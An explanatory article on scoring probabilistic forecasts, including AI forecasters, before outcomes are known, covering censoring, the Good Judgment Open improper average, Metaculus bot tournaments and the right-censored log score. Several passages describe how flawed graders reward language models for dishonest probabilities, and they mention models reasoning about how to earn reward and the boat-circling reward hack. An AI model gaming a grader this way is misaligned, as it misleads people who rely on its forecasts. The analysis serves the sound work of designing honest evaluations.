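# Scoring and Training AI Forecasters Before Outcomes Are Known

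## What an open question does to a proper score

A probabilistic forecast gives the probability of an event whose outcome the forecaster does not know, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. Meteorologists and users of public forecasting websites make such forecasts, and researchers now ask language models for them too. Telling good forecasters from bad ones, or training a model to forecast better, requires comparing the forecasts with what happened. A scoring rule is the formula for this comparison. It takes the stated probability and the outcome and returns a score.

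A two-line proof shows that the scoring rules in common use reward honesty, but it assumes that the grader knows the outcome. A forecast of tomorrow's rain can be graded after a day, but many questions that people want to put to AI systems take years to resolve. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025), the gold standard is to ask about the future and score the answers as events unfold, but this is too slow for comparing new models, so researchers mostly use questions that have already resolved. That leaves open questions, whose outcomes are not yet known at the time of grading, and the grader must decide how to handle them.

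### Two scores and a proof

Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed the first of the two standard scores because forecasters had reason to game the older ones. It is often easier, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, observed, to work out how different forecasts would affect the score than to work out the weather. A forecaster who does so ends up "hedging" or "playing the system". For a yes/no question the modern Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a confident wrong one scores 1, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. (Brier's own version adds up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its values are twice as large.)

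The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and lower is again better. It differs from the Brier score mainly at the extremes. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a guide for users of a public forecasting platform, moving from 99% to 99.9% improves the log score by 0.009 if the event happens and worsens it by 2.3 if it does not. A forecaster who says 100% and is wrong gets an infinitely bad score.

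Under the standard definition, given in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), a scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what it believes, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Many reasonable-looking formulas aren't proper. Suppose the score is the probability given to the correct answer, with higher better, and the question is whether a fair die will land on six. A forecaster who reports the true 17% expects about 0.72. Reporting 5% raises that to 0.80, and reporting 0% raises it further. *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues, 2022) points out that a rule awarding 42 to every forecast is proper but useless, because honesty scores no better than anything else. Accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, has a milder form of this defect, since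 51% and 99% earn the same credit.

The Brier score is strictly proper. Let b be the forecaster's belief that the answer is "yes" and p its report. With probability b the score will be (1 − p)², and with probability 1 − b it will be p². The expected score is therefore

b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p² = (p − b)² + b(1 − b).

The second term measures the event's own unpredictability and does not depend on the report. The first term is zero when p equals b and positive otherwise, so the honest report is the unique best one. For the log score, the expected value is −b ln p − (1 − b) ln(1 − p), and setting its slope to zero again gives p = b.

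### What this means for a model in training

The proof is about a forecaster that holds a belief and chooses what to report, but training a language model requires neither. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, on about 7,000 resolved news questions. For each question, the model wrote eight answers, each ending in a probability. The training program scored each answer against the outcome, subtracted the group's average score, and adjusted the model to make answers with above-average scores more likely and the rest less likely. Given answers of 30% and 60%, the update favoured 60% if the event happened and 30% if it didn't. Over many similar questions, these updates balance at the report with the best expected score. When the scoring rule is strictly proper and every outcome is known, that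 report is the true frequency of such events, given what the model can see.

In practice, training only approaches this point. Turtel and colleagues trained forecasters with five strictly proper rules that have the same theoretical optimum, and the results differed somewhat. All five forecasters had better Brier scores than the untrained model on 965 held-out questions (0.165 to 0.173, against 0.186), but the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies ranged from 0.043 with the log score to 0.095 with a rule that concentrates on forecasts near 50%. Most of the comparison uses one training run per rule, so the improvement over the untrained model is a firmer result than the small differences between rules, which may be chance.

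A poor reward shapes a model just as effectively as a good one. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to answer factual questions, first with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. That reward gives a lucky guess as much credit as knowledge and doesn't penalize false confidence. On question sets outside its training, the gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.40 to 0.46. When they added a Brier term for the stated confidence, that gap fell to 0.21. On the training task, the gap was 0.03 instead of 0.37, with almost the same share of right answers.

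They also found that if the log score replaces the Brier score in the combined reward, the model can score higher by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong, with 0% confidence, than by giving one with an even chance of being right, with 50% confidence. The wrong answer scores 0. The even-chance answer gains 0.5 on average for correctness but loses 0.69 on the log score, for an average of about -0.19. A proper score therefore guarantees nothing about the larger grading scheme that uses it, which includes the choice of which questions to grade.

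Training leads to the same result whether or not the model intends any of this. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes taking unintended actions that earn high reward from actively reasoning about what would earn it. The well-known game-playing program that steered its boat in circles did the first without any concept of reward. Meinke thinks current models commonly do the second as well. A model that reasons this way might use a description of the grading to work out which report would earn the most reward, while a simpler model would have to find that report by chance during training.

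### Censoring

Medical statisticians have dealt with open questions for decades. When a trial closes after some years, some patients have died and others are still alive. For the survivors, statisticians know only that death had not happened by then. This is called censoring, which means that observation stops before the event has happened. Each case has an event time, when the event happens (if it ever does), and a censoring time, the moment until which someone observed or could have observed the case. Zobolas and colleagues describe the data as containing only the earlier of these two times and a marker showing which one it was.

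For a forecasting question, the event time runs from the day the question opened to the day the event happens, and the censoring time is the question's age on the day of grading. When the grader scores everything on one date, the censoring is "administrative", and the grader knows the censoring time of every question, including those that have already resolved. Customer data often have this form. In *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring*, Kvamme and Borgan (2019) studied subscribers to a music service who had joined at different times and whose records ran to 29 January 2017.

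Statisticians usually assume independent censoring, which means that, given what is known about a case, the time at which observation stops does not help predict when the event will happen. This assumption fails in a clinical trial if the sickest patients tend to leave early, and in a question set if, for example, the more recent questions concern faster-moving events.

### Two hundred questions

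In a hypothetical set of 200 questions of the form "Will this event happen within ten years of the question's opening?", half opened ten years ago and half two years ago. Each event has a 10% chance of happening within two years of its question's opening and a 40% chance within ten. The opening date carries no information about the event, so censoring is independent.

On grading day, all 100 old questions have resolved, 40 as "yes" and 60 as "no" (taking the counts at their expected values). Of the 100 young ones, 10 have resolved "yes". None has resolved "no", because a question can resolve "no" only after the full ten years. The other 90 are open, and 30 of them will eventually resolve "yes".

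A forecaster who cannot tell old questions from young ones gives the same answer to all of them. The honest answer is 40%. If the grader drops the open questions, 50 of the remaining 110 are "yes", so the best report is 45.5%. If the grader counts the open questions as "no", 50 of all 200 are "yes", and the best report is 25%.

The penalties for honesty look small, but training responds to small differences that all point the same way, as these do. If the grader drops open questions, a forecaster who says 40%, the honest forecast, gets an average Brier score of 0.251, while one who says 45.5% gets 0.248. If the grader counts open questions as "no", the honest forecast scores 0.210 and a forecast of 25% scores 0.188. Another formula wouldn't help. The log score also favors 45.5% and 25%, because every strictly proper rule gives the best expected score to a forecast that matches the frequency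 of "yes" among the cases the grader scores, as the grader labels them.

The distortion from dropping has a simple general form. Write g₁ for the chance that the grader scores a question whose true answer is "yes", and g₀ for the same chance when the true answer is "no". The best report is then

b·g₁ / (b·g₁ + (1 − b)·g₀),

which equals the belief b (for any b strictly between 0 and 1) only when g₁ and g₀ are the same. In the example the grader scores 50 of the 80 questions whose true answer is "yes" and 60 of the 120 whose true answer is "no", which makes g₁ 0.625 and g₀ 0.5. Independent censoring does not close the gap. The opening dates are as good as random, but whether a young question stays in the set depends on whether its event came early. *On the estimation of inverse-probability-of-censoring weights* describes the same effect in patient data: excluding the censored cases leaves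 a sample with too many early events.

Both shortcuts are familiar in medicine. *Data mining for censored time-to-event data* (2014), on predicting cardiovascular events within five years, notes that treating unfinished cases as non-events is known to bias the estimated probabilities. In *An empirical analysis of dealing with patients who are lost to follow-up*, Reps, Rijnbeek and colleagues (2021) compared several ways of handling incomplete cases in American health records, where 60.5% of the patients in one sample lacked the full three years of observation. They warn against removing incomplete cases only when the event has not been observed, as dropping open questions does. They advise keeping the incomplete patients in, even though an ordinary yes/no model then counts some future events as "no". This advice seems more favorable to the second shortcut than the example is. That may be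 partly because one of their main measures looks only at how a model ranks patients by risk, and the ranking can stay accurate even when every probability is too low, whereas a Brier score penalizes probabilities that are too low.

### When the forecaster can see the dates

Real forecasters usually know when a question opened, or can guess. Now the best report may differ between old and young questions.

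| What the grader does with open questions | Best report, dates hidden | Best report on old questions | Best report on young questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits until they resolve | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Drops them | 45.5% | 40% | 100% |
| Counts them as "no" | 25% | 40% | 10% |

Counting open questions as "no" makes 10% the best report on the young questions, which would be a sound answer if the question were whether the event happens within two years. Dropping open questions is worse, because the grader then scores a young question only if it came out "yes", so g₀ is zero and the best report is 100% whatever the forecaster believes. A forecaster who reports 100% on the young questions has an average Brier score of 0.218 on grading day, better than the 0.251 for honest reporting. Eight years later, when the last young question resolves, its average on those questions will be 0.60, against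 0.24 for honest reporting, and its log score will be infinitely bad.

Kvamme and Borgan derived this result for survival data and then demonstrated it with neural networks. They simulated 10,000 cases with the same true risk and random censoring times, and trained networks with a log score that ignored cases once they were censored. A network without access to the censoring times overstated the chance of the event throughout. A second network, given an input that revealed each case's censoring time, followed the truth reasonably well up to that time, but then its predicted chance that the event had still not happened fell to zero. Kvamme and Borgan acknowledge that their simulation made the censoring times unusually easy to identify. When they hid the times behind a complicated function of many inputs, the network could not exploit them as much. Forecasting questions, however, often state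 their opening date, which can make the censoring time easy to infer.

Paleka and colleagues found the same flaw in tests of language models on past questions. In what they call logical leakage, the answer can be deduced from the fact that the question had already resolved when it was selected. Suppose a visitor from 2035 asks whether humans will find alien life before 2040, and can already grade the answer. The answer must be "yes", because a "no" could not be confirmed until 2040. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set, and at least 10% in another, had resolved early in this way.

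The direction of the error depends on which answer a question can resolve to early. "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?", an example from Metaculus, can resolve early only as "yes". "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?", from Paleka and colleagues, could resolve early only as "no". A grader who dropped open questions of that second type would reward forecasts of 0%.

### What a grader can do

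Waiting for the open questions to resolve preserves the guarantee but, in the example, takes another eight years. Dropping them or counting them as "no" gives a score today, but with the distortions just computed. A grader may instead reweight the resolved questions so that those observed for long enough also represent similar questions that are still open.

Another option is to score only the period the grader has observed. Kvamme and Borgan do this for a fixed horizon by removing every case too young to have reached it, including those where the event has already happened. In the example, their method discards all 100 young questions, including the ten early "yes" answers, and the best report on the rest is again 40%. This loses half the data, though the grader can still use the young questions to test a forecast for the first two years. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival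 Data* (2026) adapts the score to each case's censoring time, so young cases count for as long as the grader has observed them.

Finally, until the outcome is known, the grader can score forecasts against a stand-in, such as the current market price or the average forecast of a human crowd. A stand-in is available for a question that opened yesterday, and the forecaster's best report then depends on what it expects the stand-in to be.

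## Good Judgment Open: questions that can close early

Good Judgment Open is a website where anyone can forecast world events. A question may stay open for months, and forecasters can revise their answers every day. The site gives each day's standing forecast a Brier score and averages the daily scores, which rewards people for being right early. If only the last forecast counted, the best plan would be to wait until the answer was nearly clear.

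Good Judgment Open scores a question only after its outcome is known, so it neither drops open questions nor counts them as "no". But Sempere and Lawsen (2021) proved in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that its scoring rule is improper, because the site averages over only the days a question was open. If a question planned for a year closes after two weeks because the event has happened, those two weeks of forecasts count for as much as a full year of forecasts on a question that stayed open all year.

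### Why 74% beats an honest 10%

Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks and no chance after that. If it doesn't happen, the question stays open for the rest of the year and closes "no". A forecaster reports p for the first two weeks, then 0% if the question is still open.

If the event happens, the average covers only the two weeks when the report was p, and the score is (1 − p)². If it does not happen, p stood for 2 weeks out of 52 and the other 50 weeks score a perfect zero, so the average is (2/52)p². The expected score is

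0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²,

and it is lowest, which is to say best, at

p = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52),

or about 74%. An honest forecaster who says 10% expects a score of 0.081. One who says 74% expects 0.026.

If a forecaster has belief b and the early window takes up a share s of the question's planned length, the best first report is b / (b + (1 − b)s). This is the previous section's formula for dropped questions, with weights in place of chances. The first fortnight gets its full weight if the answer is "yes" and a weight of only s if the answer is "no". The formula multiplies the forecaster's odds by 1/s. Here s is 1/26, so odds of 1 to 9 become 26 to 9.

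The distortion arises only because the answer affects the closing date. A question about which side will win a court case closes on the day of the ruling, whoever wins. Even if that day is unknown in advance, both answers carry the same weight as long as the timing is unrelated to who wins, and an honest forecast is again best. A question that can close early only as "no", such as whether a minister will stay in office all year, pushes forecasts down instead. With the same numbers, a forecaster who is 90% sure that the minister will stay does best to say 26%.

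Sempere and Lawsen also consider a more extreme case, where the true chance is 1% and the early window is one day out of two years. They give the best report as 99.86% and conclude that, since the site accepts only whole percentages, a forecaster who believes 1% should enter 100%. The 99.86% is a mistake that comes from putting 1 into the formula instead of the probability, 0.01. The correct best report is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99/730), or about 88%. They are still right that the best report can get arbitrarily close to 100% as the early window shrinks. But with a one-day window, a forecaster who believes 1% should enter 100% only if the question is planned to run for at least about 54 years.

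Smaller distortions are probably more typical. In another of their examples, an event has a 60% chance of happening in the first half of a question's life and no chance afterwards. The best report doubles the odds, to 75%. Its expected score is 0.15, compared with 0.168 for an honest report of 60% (lower is better). An ordinary Brier score on the first report would have favored the honest one, with an expected 0.24 compared with 0.2625.

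When the risk is spread evenly over time, the distortion shrinks as the deadline approaches. Sempere and Lawsen describe an event that has a 25% chance of happening on each of four days, if it has not happened already. The best report for each day is shown below.

| Forecast made before | Honest report | Best report under the site's average |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 68% | 84% |
| Day 2 | 58% | 68% |
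| Day 3 | 44% | 48% |
| Day 4 | 25% | 25% |

On the last day, the question will run its full length whatever happens, so forecasters can no longer exploit the rule. A crowd that followed the rule's incentives would start with forecasts that were too high on such questions, then lower them faster than the passage of time justified.

Sempere and Lawsen use the Cuban missile crisis to answer the objection that few questions have this form and that the effect averages out. If Good Judgment had asked at the start of the crisis whether there would be a nuclear exchange in the next two years, most of the danger would have been in the first days, and forecasters would have had the strongest reason to misreport when an accurate probability was most useful. Many common questions also have this form, such as whether a leader will fall or two parties will announce a deal before some date.

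### Do forecasters respond to it?

Sempere and Lawsen offer as suggestive evidence a Good Judgment Open question on whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would cease to be prime minister of Thailand before 23 April 2021. The crowd's forecast started near 66%, which they consider far too high, and its later fall did not match what the passage of time alone would produce. When the question opened, Prayut had held office for 2,346 days. Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of a change only from how long there has been none, gives about 7% for the question's 182 days.

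This is weak evidence because it comes from a single question, which they selected, and nobody recorded what the forecasters privately believed. Laplace's rule uses no information about Thai politics, and the crowd may simply have thought the government was in danger, then changed its mind when the government survived. A real test would compare many questions that can close early with similar ones that cannot, and check whether the first forecasts are too high only for the questions that can close early.

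Sempere and Lawsen do not think that the Thai forecasters gamed the score on purpose, and their argument doesn't depend on it. People who happen to start with high probabilities on such questions will rise in the rankings, which matters because the company Good Judgment recruits its "Superforecasters" from the top 2% of the site's users. Others will learn the habit from their scores, much as a language model in training would drift toward 74% if this average were its reward.

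The flaw might also have affected research findings. The Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, reported that "extremizing" crowd averages, for example by moving 70% to 85% and 30% to 15%, improves them. In the four-day example above, an extremized series of 75%, 65%, 35% and 20% scores a few percent better than the honest forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen infer that part of the benefit of extremizing could be an artifact of the improper score, though they guess that this part is small.

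The table suggests another reason to think it small. The extremized series wins because its first two forecasts are higher than the honest ones; its last two are lower, which loses it points. The rule rewards moving a forecast toward whichever answer can come early. For a 30% forecast on an event that can only come early as "yes", that means raising the forecast, whereas extremizing would lower it. The project's lead was also large. By Good Judgment's own account, its superforecasters were 35% to 72% more accurate than any other team, while Sempere and Lawsen estimate the possible illegitimate advantage at 10% to 20%.

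Good Judgment said that it already knew of the problem and had raised it with IARPA during the tournament, but that other participants had voted against correcting it. The company added that the private platform the Superforecasters use has a proper scoring rule.

### Weighting by planned length

The repair is to divide by the number of days for which the question was supposed to stay open, however early it closes. If a year-long question closes after two weeks, the forecaster's average Brier score for those weeks is multiplied by 2/52, and the remaining 50 weeks add nothing. In the first example the expected score becomes

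(2/52) × [0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9p²].

The term in brackets is the ordinary expected Brier score, which is best when the forecaster reports 10%. An honest forecaster now scores 0.0035, while one who exaggerates by reporting 74% scores 0.019, which is more than five times worse.

Sempere and Lawsen justify the repair in general by treating each day as a separate question about the same event. If the platform gives each day a proper score and multiplies it by a weight fixed beforehand, the forecaster has no reason to misreport on any day. The original average breaks this condition because it sets the first day's weight only after the answer is known. For the same reason, the repair needs a planned closing date that nobody changes once forecasting has begun.

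This repair means that forecasters earn few points on questions that resolve quickly. Metaculus, which uses the repaired form, has a Baseline score on which a 50% forecast earns 0 and a perfect one earns 100. Someone who says 80% from the first day and is right gets 68 points if the question runs its full year. If the event happens after two weeks, the same forecast earns 2.6. According to Sempere and Lawsen, this surprised new users often enough that Metaculus added an explanation to its help pages. Questions on which something happened fast also have little effect on a ranking built on such scores, though foresight may have been most useful on those questions.

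Metaculus adopted time-averaging years before the criticism of Good Judgment Open. In *New scoring system* (2016), Metaculus announced a score that would reward people for being right for as much of the time as possible, and said that it also fixed a concern about early resolutions. Under the current rules, Metaculus averages scores over the whole period from the opening to the scheduled close, with zeros for the time after an early resolution. It calls this "score truncation", though Sempere and Lawsen describe the same fix as not truncating the participation rate. A zero on this scale means "no better than chance", whereas a zero Brier score means "perfect", but the difference does not affect honesty because forecasters get the zeros after an early resolution whatever they reported earlier.

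### The platforms and their AI tournaments in 2026

Sempere and Lawsen described Good Judgment Open as it worked in 2021, and the reply they report includes no plan to change the public site. They also criticized CSET-Foretell, a site for technology and security questions that, like Good Judgment Open, ran on software from Cultivate Labs. CSET-Foretell started at Georgetown University and moved to the University of Maryland and then to RAND, which has since ended the program and keeps the site as a read-only archive.

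Metaculus still applies its truncation rule to ordinary questions, but its main tournaments for AI systems avoid the problem more simply, by counting one forecast per question, taken at a fixed time. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a tournament that ran from January to April 2026, in which 173 bots, most of them built on commercial language models, answered questions that each stayed open for an hour and a half. Metaculus took each bot's forecast as it stood when the question closed to new forecasts, and later compared its log score with those of the other bots. One question was whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. A filing in January would have settled it early, but the forecast would have counted as much as if the deadline had passed without a filing.

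Scoring forecasts at a single moment also makes it easier to compare forecasters who work at different speeds. Ten professional forecasters had three days for each of 99 of the questions, while the bots answered in the last hour and a half. An average over the three days would have reflected speed as well as skill. At the close, the professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 1.25 points per question, a gap Metaculus found too small to distinguish from chance.

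The drawback is that the score does not measure how well a bot revises its forecasts as news arrives. In a smaller contest called Market Pulse, Metaculus (2026) requires bots to keep updating while a question is open. If the usual time-averaged score applies there, the rule about scheduled closing dates does too. The popular yearly contest announced in *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026), which also admits bots, is closer to the main AI tournaments because it ranks entrants by a snapshot of their forecasts on 17 January, although the questions cover the whole year.

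A score with fixed weights is proper once every question has resolved, and Metaculus waits until then to pay prizes. This was practical for the spring tournament because its questions were short-term, and Metaculus scheduled most of them to resolve by 8 May. Metaculus also annulled 30 of the 327 questions, which gives forecasters no reason to misreport their beliefs if annulment was equally likely whether the answer was "yes" or "no".

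Rankings that appear before all the questions have resolved leave out the open ones, so they favor whichever answer can come early. Weighting by planned length does not fix this. In the tenth week of a set of questions like the one in the first example, only the questions that resolved "yes" have scores, and multiplying all those scores by the same 2/52 leaves the order of the forecasters unchanged.

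For its FutureEval model leaderboard, Metaculus runs the major AI models with a fixed prompt on most of its open questions, scores them as the questions resolve and updates the ranking continuously. A newly added model therefore gets its first scores on the questions that resolve fastest. The leaderboard compares models on the same questions, which adjusts for difficulty but not for the surplus of early "yes" answers. That surplus favors any model that leans toward "yes". The size of the effect depends on how many long-running questions are included, and it should shrink for each model as its open questions resolve. The models cannot adapt to the ranking because the prompt is fixed, but a developer who chose between versions of a model by their early positions on such a leaderboard would be selecting for forecasts that are too high.

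## The right-censored log score: grading only what has been observed

A grader who leaves open questions out of a ranking discards evidence. If a question opened two years ago and is still open, the event did not happen in that time, which counts against anyone who expected it to happen quickly. The grader can cut off the forecast where the observation ends and compare the two, which uses that evidence without guessing how the question will end.

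### Censoring the forecast along with the data

The principle comes from econometrics, where forecast users may care only about large losses or high inflation. *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (De Punder, Diks and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a game. Jim draws a ball from a vase that holds one silver, two orange and three blue balls, and wins a car only if the ball is silver. He doesn't know the numbers and guesses one silver, four orange and one blue. His friend Pam guesses two silver, one orange and three blue. Pam's forecast has the better expected log score, by 0.20, mainly because she is right about the blue balls.

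But Jim does not care which losing ball he draws. Suppose the grader merges orange and blue into one outcome, "not silver", and adds the probabilities each forecast gave them. Jim's forecast gives silver a probability of 1/6, which is correct, and Pam's gives it 1/3. Jim's forecast now has the better expected score, by 0.07.

The grader scores an open question only on the period observed so far. The forecaster first states a whole curve, F(t), the probability that the event happens within time t of the question's opening. The curve need not reach 100%, since the event may never happen. If the question is two years old, the grader keeps the curve up to year two and merges everything later into a single outcome, "not by year two", with probability 1 − F(2). The grader then records either the date of the event or "not by year two" and applies an ordinary strictly proper score.

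The usual guarantee holds because the merged forecast covers every outcome the grader could have recorded. De Punder and colleagues prove that merging makes any strictly proper score that can handle the merged outcome strictly proper for the region of interest. A forecast then does as well as the truth only if it matches the truth in that region.

An older method scores only the cases inside the region and rescales the forecast so that its probabilities there add up to 100%. In the vase game, this gives Jim and Pam the same score, since both end up with 100% on silver. On young questions, it would test how well a forecast predicted when the early events happened, but not how many there were. Dropping open questions is worse, because the grader removes cases from the data without rescaling the forecast to match.

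### When the censoring time is unknown

A grader who scores all questions on one date knows how long each has been under observation, but doctors running a trial often don't know how long they could have observed each patient. If a patient dies in the first year, nobody may know whether that patient would have stayed until the end or moved away in the second year.

*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, by Jonkers and colleagues, handles unknown censoring times by averaging. If a case is still open when observation stops, its censoring time is known. If the event happened at time t, the censoring time could have been anything from t onward. The grader calculates the score for each possible censoring time, as before, and averages the scores, weighting each by how common that time is among similar cases. The weights must come from the study's design or records and be the same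 for every forecaster, because weights computed from the forecast itself can give a wrong forecast a better score than the true one.

Jonkers and colleagues prove that the averaged score is still proper. Its expected value is the same as that of the score a grader would give knowing every censoring time. Under independent censoring, given what is known about a case, the distribution of its event time is the same whether its censoring time is short or long. The true forecast therefore has the best expected score at each censoring time, and so also on average.

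### The formula and its proof

For the log score, the principle gives a short formula. Let f(t) be the forecast's density at time t, which is roughly the probability per day that it gives to the event happening around then. The right-censored log score is

−ln f(t) if the event happened at time t,

−ln(1 − F(c)) if the question was still open at time c.

As before, lower scores are better. The second line also applies to a question that resolves "no" at its deadline, with c as the deadline. A question that resolved "no" after ten years is therefore the same kind of observation as one still open after two, and differs only in how long it went without the event happening.

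For an event observed at time t, the score is −ln f(t) whatever the censoring time would have been. Averaging over possible censoring times therefore doesn't change the score, and the grader doesn't need to know their distribution. The Brier score, by contrast, needs weights based on that distribution.

Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks*, give a short proof that the score is proper. It starts with a single censoring time c. If f\* and F\* describe the truth, the expected score of a forecast is

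−∫₀ᶜ f\*(t) ln f(t) dt − (1 − F\*(c)) ln(1 − F(c)).

Subtracting the expected score of the true forecast leaves

F\*(c) · D₁ + D₂.

D₂ is the penalty for misjudging whether the event would happen by time c. D₁ is the penalty for misjudging when it would happen, among events that happen by then. Both are Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how much two distributions differ and are zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. So no forecast can score better on average than the true distribution, at any censoring time or mixture of censoring times. If the true chance of the event within two years is 10% and a forecaster says 25%, D₂ is about 0.07.

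Rindt and colleagues took the argument for a single censoring time from earlier econometric work and extended it to random censoring times. They assume the event time and the censoring time are independent given what is known about the case. Zobolas and colleagues instead assume the two are independent across the whole set of cases, and neither assumption implies the other. Suppose a question set contains old questions about treaties and new ones about software releases, which tend to resolve faster. Across the whole set, new questions then tend to resolve faster than old ones. If age makes no difference within each topic, the first assumption holds for a forecaster who sees the topic, but the second fails.

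Neither assumption holds if something hidden affects both the event time and the censoring time. Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this dependent censoring and point out that graders generally cannot detect it from the observed data. A grader has to justify assuming it is absent by using knowledge of how people chose the questions.

### From one number to a curve

The first section's example used 200 ten-year questions, half asked ten years ago and half two years ago. The true chance of the event is 10% within two years and 40% within ten, but a forecaster scored best by reporting 45.5% when the grader dropped open questions and 25% when the grader counted them as "no".

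To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that the forecaster states only two points on the curve. Let a be the chance of the event within two years, and h the chance that it happens in years three to ten if it has not happened before. On grading day, 20 events have happened within two years of opening, 10 among the old questions and 10 among the young. The other 180 questions passed the two-year mark without an event. Of the 90 old questions among them, 30 later resolved "yes" and 60 resolved "no". The total score is

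−[20 ln a + 180 ln(1 − a)] − [30 ln h + 60 ln(1 − h)].

The first bracket is best at a = 20/200, or 10%, and the second at h = 30/90, or one third. The best ten-year probability is therefore 10% + 90% × 1/3 = 40%, which is the honest forecast. Young questions appear only in the first bracket, so they help test the two-year probability but don't directly test the forecast for later years.

The table gives average scores for several forecasts, with lower scores better.

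| Forecast for year 2 | Forecast for year 10 | Young questions | Old questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% (honest) | 0.325 | 0.898 | 0.612 |
| 10% | 45.5% | 0.325 | 0.905 | 0.615 |
| 10% | 25% | 0.325 | 0.972 | 0.649 |
| 10% | 95% | 0.325 | 2.076 | 1.201 |
| 25% | 40% | 0.398 | 1.014 | 0.706 |

Young questions get lower (better) scores than old ones even when the forecast is honest, because less can happen in two years than in ten. A forecaster scored mainly on young questions would look better even if its forecasts were no better, so forecasters can be compared fairly only on the same questions at the same age. Zobolas and colleagues give similar advice for medical benchmarks. They found that the share of censored cases changes the level of the score, so they recommend comparing models by rank.

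The 100 young questions also add little information about the ten-year probability. Estimating it from the 100 old questions alone gives a standard error of 4.9 percentage points, and adding the young questions reduces that only to 4.7. They help more with the two-year probability, where they reduce the standard error from 3.0 to 2.1 points.

This works only if the forecaster supplies the whole curve, for instance as a probability for the end of each year. If it gives only one number for the deadline, a grader could fill in the curve by assuming, for example, that the event is equally likely to happen in each year that it has not happened yet. A ten-year forecast of 40% then implies 9.7% by year two, which happens to be close to the truth here. But if the event cannot happen before an election in year eight, the same forecast still implies 9.7% by year two. A forecaster who believes 40% would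 then get the best score on a question graded before the election by reporting 0%.

### How fine the curve must be

Listing probabilities for separate periods creates another problem when a question is partway through a period on grading day. Yanagisawa (2023) studied this case in *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis*. A common shortcut scores the question as if it had stayed open until the end of the period. With a single ten-year period, this is the same as counting every open question as "no", and the best report in the example is again 25%.

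Yanagisawa's exact version splits each open question between two outcomes, "happens later in this period" and "doesn't happen in this period". In the example, an event that has not happened by year two has a one-third chance of happening by year ten, so each of the 90 open questions counts as one third of a "yes" and two thirds of a "no". This adds 30 to the 50 events already seen, for a total of 80 out of 200, and the best report is 40%. But the grader must already know the true curve to choose one third, and that curve is what the forecasters are supposed to estimate.

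The problem almost disappears when the periods are short, because little can happen between the time of censoring and the end of the period. Yanagisawa's experiments on three medical datasets suggest using more than 16 periods. He says the proof by Rindt and colleagues implicitly assumes short periods, but their proof is about forecasts with a continuous density, which avoid the problem. Many of the models that people score this way do have it. A grader who chooses the questions can avoid it entirely by ending the periods at the ages that the questions will have reached on grading day, as in the two-point example.

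The score requires a density, which may be one reason it is less popular than its theory would suggest. Rindt and colleagues had to approximate densities for several standard survival models because those models only give probabilities at fixed times. Lillelund and colleagues reviewed 92 survival papers from 2023 to 2025 and judged that about 72% used measures that did not match their stated aims, often without justifying their assumptions about censoring. The most common measure was the C-index, which checks only whether a model ranks cases in the right order. Lillelund and colleagues say the log score is rarely used for final evaluation, and they rank it the hardest to interpret of seven measures.

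Models that do well on the C-index do not always do well on the log score. Rindt and colleagues compared many versions of their own model on five datasets and found a correlation of only 0.17 between the rankings by log score and by a version of the C-index.

### What an early grade cannot test

In the table, the score on young questions is 0.325 whether the ten-year forecast is 25% or 95%. This limit comes from the data, so another scoring formula would not remove it. If events happened at the same rate in two worlds for two years and at very different rates afterwards, a grader at the two-year mark would have the same observations in both. No score based on those observations could favour the right ten-year forecast in each world.

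Jonkers and colleagues define the identifiable region as the stretch of time that the data can test. It contains every time t for which a case of the kind in question has some chance of staying under observation beyond t. They prove that a score built from a strictly proper one is strictly proper within this region, so only a forecast that matches the truth there gets the best expected score. No score can be strictly proper beyond the region. In their example of a study that follows everyone for two years, a five-year probability and an average time to the event both rely on extrapolation.

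How much of the forecaster's curve is tested depends on whether the forecaster can see when each question opened. If the opening dates are hidden, the forecaster must give old and young questions the same curve, and the old questions test it for the full ten years. If the dates are visible, the forecaster can give young questions their own curve, which nothing tests after year two. Reporting 95% for year ten on those questions then neither raises nor lowers its score, whereas exaggerating did raise its score when the grader dropped open questions.

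If all forecasts are graded on the same day, a question's opening date fixes its censoring time, so the event time and censoring time are independent given that date. This is an advantage of showing forecasters the date, and they can then allow for recent questions being about faster-moving events. Hiding the date lets the grader test a longer stretch of the curve, but only by assuming that newer questions will turn out like older ones.

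A language model trained on such questions may well apply what it learned from the old ones to the young ones. Its ten-year forecasts could then be good, but if they were bad, the rewards from young questions would not correct them.

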